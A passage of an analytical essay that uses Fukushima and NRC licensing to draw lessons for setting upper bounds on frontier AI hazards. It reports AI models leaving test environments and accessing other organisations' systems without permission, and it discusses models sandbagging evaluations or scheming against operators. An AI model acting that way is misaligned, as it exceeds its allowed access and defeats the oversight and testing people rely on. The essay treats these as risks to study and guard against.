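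The thresholds could add events to the analysis as well as remove them. Kevin Coyne of the NRC said that operating records put the loss of a safety-grade electrical bus, which distributes power to equipment, at about 1 in 1,000 a year. That loss could therefore become a design-basis event. The sudden ejection of a control rod would probably move to a lower class. Records can support such reclassification because similar equipment has run for decades at many plants. They are much less help with floods and earthquakes that occur once in a million years.

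Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, argued that the NRC was relying on risk calculations more than the method could support. Lyman wanted to keep a core of fixed standards that every plant must meet, and warned that leaving so much to the judgement of NRC staff would damage public confidence.

The advisers' draft letter supported the proposal overall but raised a related problem. The rules for station blackouts and similar events exist because water-cooled reactors had unexpected problems in operation. A new design may have different, undiscovered weaknesses, so following the old rules does not guarantee that it has enough layers of protection. The letter asked the NRC to say when such a design needs a separate assessment. This objection is stronger than a general distrust of numbers, because an event nobody has thought of has no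 estimated frequency to compare with a threshold.

The advisers also worried that rules written so quickly might contradict one another. The July proposal is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* counts eight proposals with comment periods in July and August.

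The thresholds were still a proposal in late October 2026. Comments had closed on 31 August, and the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December. According to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026), a separate rule was the first major change to its reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the executive order. That rule lets companies reuse safety evidence from reactors that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already authorised.

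The NRC's summary of the July proposal mentions no change to section 50.155, the FLEX rule. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a second proposal, in September, would update how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants, which presumably means the backfit rule. If the NRC makes backfits harder to impose, new hazard estimates will have less effect on existing plants.

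### The costs of excessive caution

Regulators can also demand too much, and the aftermath of the accident is evidence of the harm this can do. In its 2020/2021 report, the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation concluded that there were no documented health effects among Fukushima residents directly attributable to radiation from the accident, and that future effects were unlikely to be discernible. But Fukushima Prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 disaster-related deaths, mostly of elderly people, from causes such as the strain of evacuation and interrupted medical care. Some of them had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. In the nursing homes that Shuhei Nomura and colleagues studied, residents died at about 2.7 times the usual rate after evacuation.

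The radiation may still have caused some cancers, because a small increase would be impossible to detect among the many that occur anyway. Doses were low partly because people left and because the wind carried much of the radioactive material out to sea. The evacuation deaths are a strong argument for moving hospital patients more carefully and for letting people stay where doses are low. They are also a reason to prevent meltdowns, since without one nobody would have had to flee the radiation.

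Keeping reactors shut can also cause deaths. After the accident, Japan gradually stopped all its reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated that Japan and Germany could have prevented about 28,000 deaths from air pollution between 2011 and 2017 by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. Both figures come from models that depend on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, but the harm is plausible.

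A rough calculation compares these deaths with the danger of running a vulnerable plant. Spread over four years and about 50 idle reactors, 1,280 deaths come to about six per reactor each year. If a reactor melts down once in 1,000 years and each accident causes 2,300 deaths, running it causes 2.3 deaths a year on average. By this measure, a long shutdown could cause more deaths than it prevented, even at a plant with a high risk of meltdown. The calculation leaves out lost homes and land and the chance of a much worse accident, so it does not justify running such a plant without better protection.

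The argument against excessive caution therefore applies most strongly to long shutdowns and badly planned evacuations, and much less to sealing doors or moving pumps uphill, which cost little and can often be done while a plant keeps running. Where the danger is not immediate, a regulator can set a deadline for such work, as the NRA did when it gave owners a fixed period to build backup control facilities against terrorist attack. Kyushu Electric missed that deadline at its Sendai plant and had to stop Unit 1 in March 2020 until the facility was ready.

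## Setting upper bounds on the hazards of advanced AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, also have to prepare for dangers of unknown size. Someone might use a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or a model might act in ways its operators did not intend. Some researchers have looked to nuclear safety for ways to limit these risks, and several cite Fukushima.

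*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern arms races, deterrence and treaties. A more recent group covers domestic safety rules, including those for nuclear power, and comes closest to the problem TEPCO faced.

### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear safety

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power with aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine deterministic requirements with probabilistic estimates. An airliner, for instance, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy certifies submarine hulls only on evidence that inspectors can verify, such as measurements and tests, so it does not accept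 calculated probabilities.

Touzet and colleagues want a similar combination for AI. In one version, developers would estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, and regulators would compare the results with a preset limit. For the most severe harms, whose probability they argue must be zero, developers would have to prove that a system is safe. They concede that nobody can do this yet, because a deterministic analysis needs a short, stable list of accidents. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways to list, may gain unexpected abilities, and can find ways around its rules. Nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes either, such as losing control of a model.

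They therefore call for research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Fukushima suggests a limit to that approach too. TEPCO's deterministic analysis showed that the plant was safe against a 5.7 m tsunami, which may well have been correct. But a proof of safety covers only the events that someone chose to include, so it cannot reduce the probability of harm to zero.

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, recommend strategies that need no probabilities. The standard measure of yearly risk is

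*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the yearly frequency of event *i* and *c*ᵢ is the harm it does. Like the sum behind a hazard curve, this leaves out any event that the analysts did not think of. Gutfraind and Bier draw instead on a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields. It includes safety factors, physical separation, bounding analysis and incident-response teams. Shi and Gutfraind had already tried the catalogue on an AI system that sometimes gave false answers, and judged 15 per cent of the strategies both highly promising and new to the problem. That was a much milder problem than the ones that worry AI safety researchers, so the trial is weak evidence about catastrophes.

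Some of these strategies still depend on an estimate of the hazard. A safety factor, for example, multiplies the estimate, so it fails if the estimate is far too low, as TEPCO's tsunami estimate was. Separating safety equipment from the hazard depends much less on knowing how large the hazard is. Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilistic methods to become more useful for AI as data accumulate.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a lesson about organisations from Fukushima in *Catastrophic Liability*. They cite a study by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance before 2011 encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious problems persisted while everyone followed the formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to document their decisions about risk and the reasons for them.

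*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) argues that people knew of the hazards behind Fukushima, the Challenger explosion and other disasters beforehand, but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. This is true of the tsunami risk, since TEPCO had estimated a height of 15.7 m and delayed acting on it, but not of the magnitude 9 earthquake, which hardly any seismologist expected. Better documentation could have exposed TEPCO's delay but would not have corrected the seismologists' theory.

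According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is too different because it has uses throughout the economy, it consists of software that is hard to detect, private companies develop most of it, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since we can learn from why a nuclear method would fail for AI. This defence is reasonable, provided that someone checks each step of the comparison.

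| Step for a tsunami | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Record of past tsunamis | Incidents and test results |
| Assumed earthquake | Assumed capability of the model |
| Calculation of the wave | Threat model |
| Design height | Capability threshold |
| Outside review | External auditors |

### Incidents and test results as the record

AI chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022. By the rule for quiet tsunami records, four years without a catastrophe would rule out only catastrophes that happen more often than about once every 16 months. Even that limit assumes that the danger stays the same. The fault off Fukushima changed little between 869 and 2011, but AI companies keep releasing more capable models, so an old model's good record is weak evidence about a new one.

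AI developers have the advantage of being able to test a model as often as they like. If 3,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, this excludes a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. If people make 10 million similar requests a day, the model could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers a day. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million clean tests, which is achievable, unlike a 30,000-year record of tsunamis. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that the testers never tried.

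Incidents involving real systems are better evidence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. Like a layer of tsunami sand, such an incident proves that something happened but gives only a minimum for what is possible. A model that got into one system might be able to get into a better-protected one.

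Kroll and colleagues warn that AI developers often treat good scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as proof of safety. A benchmark measures the model on its own, but harm also depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and with what other equipment.

### Assumed capability as the source

To estimate the danger from a model, a company has to assume how capable the model could be in the wrong circumstances. Test scores are a starting point, but a skilled user with better tools or instructions may get better results from the model than the testers did. Treating the best test score as the model's limit would repeat JSCE's mistake of treating the largest recorded earthquake as the largest possible.

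Older nuclear practice assumed that the largest known earthquake could happen at the point on the fault closest to the plant. An AI company could similarly assume that its new model can do anything a comparable model has done, until thorough tests show otherwise. The company would sometimes add protection that the model didn't need, and the assumption wouldn't cover capabilities that no model had yet shown.

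Companies must also decide which dangers to look for. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use), it is unclear which hazardous events developers should identify in a frontier system. For example, giving a system the wrong goal could count as a hazard in itself, or only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming against its operators.

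In September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and adds that models should not access outside systems in unintended ways. This list gives testers something definite to check, but it can also mislead, as JSCE's list of eight earthquake zones did, if companies assume that a danger missing from the list does not exist.

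### Threat models as the calculation

Even a very capable model causes harm only through further steps. A threat model describes those steps: who might misuse the model, what else they would need, and who might stop them. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published estimates of AI risk stop at capability scores, which are only an input to a risk calculation. Similarly, engineers need to know an earthquake's magnitude, but they cannot work out from it alone how high the water will rise at the plant.

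Tsunami engineers can calculate the water level with errors of only 20 to 40 per cent if they start from the right earthquake. AI researchers know from experience that more computing power and data produce more capable models, but they have no comparable theory for deriving a model's behaviour. Experts therefore have to estimate many steps in a hazard assessment by judgement.

Errors in the probability estimates for each step of an attack can multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs five steps to succeed and that experts give each a probability of 1 in 10. The estimated chance of success is then 1 in 100,000 per attempt. Suppose also that each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of three, the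 result is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and the true chance is about 1 in 400.

Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because an AI model that is more capable than the experts believe will make several steps easier at once. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. A threat model's final probability deserves much less trust than a calculated tsunami height, but the threat model can still show which step is hardest for an attacker, and therefore where another safeguard would help most.

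### Thresholds as the design level

Several AI companies have published frameworks with capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company promises stronger safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before developing it further.

A capability threshold is the point at which the existing protection stops being enough. It is more like the 10 m ground level at Units 1 to 4 than TEPCO's design height of 5.7 m, which was the hazard the plant had to withstand. The margin is the distance between the test results and the threshold, and it has to cover both errors in the tests and any later improvement in the model.

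Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Document | Level | Margin | What prompts a new test or a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Dangerous capabilities defined in advance | Sixfold in effective compute | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | A lower alert threshold, with no general figure | Regular testing |
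| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capability | No general figure | New capabilities or evidence; also a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each company defines | Required, but each company sets the size | Twelve months, or earlier if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None stated | None stated | No fixed trigger; the companies meet regularly to set standards |

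Anthropic's 2023 policy set an unusually explicit safety margin. The company aimed to design its tests so that a model that passed would need at least six times as much effective compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method) to become dangerous. It would test again after a fourfold increase, leaving a margin of 6/4, or 1.5. This margin allowed for growth between tests, but not for a test that missed a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a version of the policy under which it would informally forecast how much test results might improve before the next round.

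A company can also leave a margin by acting before it is sure. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for stricter protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule this out. The Onagawa committee reasoned similarly when it built higher because it did not know how large the old tsunamis had been.

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls for risk modelling. It also requires a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and people getting around safeguards. Those are the right things to allow for, and JSCE's 2002 method had no equivalent. But a company that sets its own margin can set it too low, and nobody yet has the data to prove that the margin is inadequate.

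The AI Act itself uses a simpler threshold. According to Kierans and colleagues, it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it places extra duties on the developer of such a model. Anyone with the training records can check this figure, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

The EU code has the clearest trigger for revision. A similar rule would at least have obliged TEPCO to reassess its estimate after HERP's forecast, although the company would probably have argued that the forecast was not a good enough reason to doubt it.

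One trigger in OpenAI's framework has no nuclear counterpart because it can weaken protection. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little once the danger exists elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one will influence the level of protection for all of them. At Fukushima, by contrast, other power companies' decisions had no effect on the height of the tsunami.

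### Outside auditors as the check

According to Mascellino, the White House accord has four layers: companies should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors to oversee everything. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

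It originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a first board review by then. The audits themselves have no deadline.

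An auditor who checks only whether a company's controls work can miss an error in the assumptions behind them. At Fukushima Daiichi, an inspector could have confirmed that the seawater pumps stood above the estimated tsunami height without noticing that the estimate was too low. AI auditors would therefore also need to question which dangers the company tested for and how capable it assumed the model to be.

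Auditors also need access to the underlying data. At Hamaoka, reviewers saw only the results the company chose to submit, and they missed the fraud for years. An AI company could similarly run several versions of a test and report only the most reassuring result. An auditor could detect this by asking for the records of every run and repeating a few of the runs.

Giving auditors good access is still not enough if nobody has to act on their findings. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic who lacks independence or influence over decisions can make it look as if a risk is being scrutinized without reducing it. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors, so much will depend on whether the board committees protect the auditors from pressure to approve a product.

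The US government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which it has kept confidential. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described discontent among smaller developers. A month later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the document. Until the government does so, outsiders cannot tell what thresholds or margins the framework contains. Some secrecy about test questions is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them, but this does not justify hiding how much margin the reviewers require.

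### A hazard that can respond to a test

Unlike an earthquake fault, an AI model might behave differently when it is being measured. Touzet and colleagues warn that risk estimates may become less reliable if models routinely sandbag, meaning that they perform below their real ability on tests.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a company initially gives a model a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

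(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023

or 2.3 per cent. Now suppose that a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 90 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that it is dangerous is still 9.5 per cent, so the company has learned almost nothing. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model could recognise those too.

Nuclear regulators have a method for hazards that adapt. They give each plant a "design basis threat", a description of the human attackers its guards must be able to defeat. Such attackers are a closer parallel for AI than a tsunami is, because planners have to assume that an attacker will look for the weakest point. Gutfraind and Bier recommend defences of this kind against people who attack AI systems and, as models become more capable, against the models themselves.

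With advanced AI, the hazard also arises inside the system, whereas TEPCO could at least assume that the sea played no part in designing or running its safety equipment. Kierans and colleagues, citing Stix and colleagues, warn that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up research, with less and less human oversight of how those models help to build their successors. If the same model also helps to write or run the safeguards, a single fault could affect both the hazard and the protection against it. Tests before public release would also come too late to prevent any harm that a model did inside the company.

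But an internal hazard is also easier to reduce. Nobody can weaken an earthquake, so TEPCO could only strengthen or move its plant. An AI company can retrain a model, limit what it can access, or decide not to build it. The better comparison may therefore be with reactor design, where engineers can sometimes remove a hazard instead of estimating its size.

### Two readings of Fukushima

People who worry about catastrophic AI risk can read the accident as a warning against inferring safety from a lack of past disasters. The earthquake record off north-eastern Japan was far too short to rule out a magnitude 9 earthquake. AI has a shorter record and a faster-changing hazard, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence of safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues for planning around the worst outcomes, because excellent average performance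 can hide rare but severe failures. It cites nuclear regulators as an example of people who plan for more than the expected outcome.

People who find the worry too speculative can argue that Fukushima shows why planners should give more weight to what investigators find than to arguments about what must be true, including theories of AI catastrophe. Sand layers and a written account of the flood of 869 correctly indicated the danger, while a theory about the largest possible earthquake proved wrong. Kroll and colleagues take a related position, rejecting discussion of risk from hypothetical future AI, especially where it draws attention away from how risks arise in real systems.

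Supporters of this reading can add that rules based on the worst case also harm people. The evacuation around Fukushima Daiichi caused deaths, and the long reactor shutdowns probably did too. Strict limits on AI could likewise delay treatments or other benefits, and the people harmed by the delay would be hard to identify.

Both readings are accurate about Fukushima, but neither settles the dispute over AI. The theory that failed had set an upper limit on the size of earthquakes, so its failure is a better reason to distrust claims that AI cannot cause a catastrophe than claims that it might. It is also a reason to distrust certainty that AI will cause one, since the seismologists' mistake was to rely on a pattern that a little more data would have disproved.

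HERP's 2002 forecast is a closer parallel to the argument for catastrophic AI risk. HERP predicted a kind of earthquake that nobody had recorded off Fukushima, but it had three examples from other parts of the same trench. AI has no past catastrophe to serve as an example, but there have been incidents in which models got into outside systems. Much of the disagreement is about whether these are small cases of the feared catastrophe or something quite different. If they are small cases, researchers can check whether further incidents become more serious as models become more capable, as would be expected. Better engineering should make the incidents rarer if they are mostly ordinary software faults.

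The geologists' success also supports the first reading in one respect, because they could look for an older record when the written one was too short. AI researchers have no older record, so a rule of waiting for field evidence could mean waiting for the harm itself. The argument about victims is strongest against expensive measures such as a long halt in development. It is much weaker against keeping test records or preparing for incidents, just as the deaths from evacuation were no argument against watertight doors.

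### Preparing for an incident of unknown cause

FLEX planners can ignore the cause of an accident because they prepare for one result, the loss of cooling. AI has no single equivalent, but the first tasks would be much the same whether a model did damage because a thief had taken control of it, an operator had given it a bad instruction, or it had pursued a goal of its own. Staff would need to find where the model was running, stop it or cut off its access, preserve the records, and warn the people affected.

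Gutfraind and Bier list several suitable strategies, including incident-response units, fault containment and forensics. They also suggest designing software to enter a safe state when something unusual happens, for example by handing the task to a person.

Several features of FLEX would carry over to such plans.

| FLEX at a nuclear plant | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Connection points installed in advance | A way to cut off a model's access, built in before release |
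| Equipment stored above the flood | Contacts, records and tools that still work if the model or its network is compromised |
| Known battery life | A known time for which a hospital or bank can work without the model |
| Timed tasks for the smallest shift | Drills at night and at weekends, with only the staff on duty |
| National centres that lend equipment | A shared team that can help several companies at once |

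The second row matters most because FLEX can fail if a flood also reaches the portable pumps. A company that relies on its AI model to detect and contain incidents would have the same problem if the model caused one.

Preparation of this kind can be worth its cost even if no catastrophe occurs. Suppose a response team costs $20 million a year and would cut the losses from a $10 billion incident by 10 per cent, or $1 billion. The team pays for itself if such incidents happen more often than once in 50 years. As with FLEX, the calculation requires an estimate of how often incidents happen, but a company can justify the expense using moderate incidents, whose frequency is easier to estimate than that of the worst ones.

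Existing commitments cover only part of this. The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Hatz cites Ortega's proposal that developers decide in advance which events they must report. Reporting helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but the response to an incident may have to begin within minutes. The White House accord requires companies to fix the problems they find, but none of the four layers Mascellino describes is an emergency response plan.

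Stopping a model also has limits that cooling a reactor does not. It cannot recall dangerous information the model has already given out, and it does not affect copies on other people's computers. Hatz notes that releasing a trained model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, has no direct nuclear parallel. For these cases, preparation has to happen where the harm would occur. Hospitals that can handle an unfamiliar disease, and utilities that can run their equipment by hand after a cyberattack, would help whether the cause was an AI model, a human attacker or an accident.
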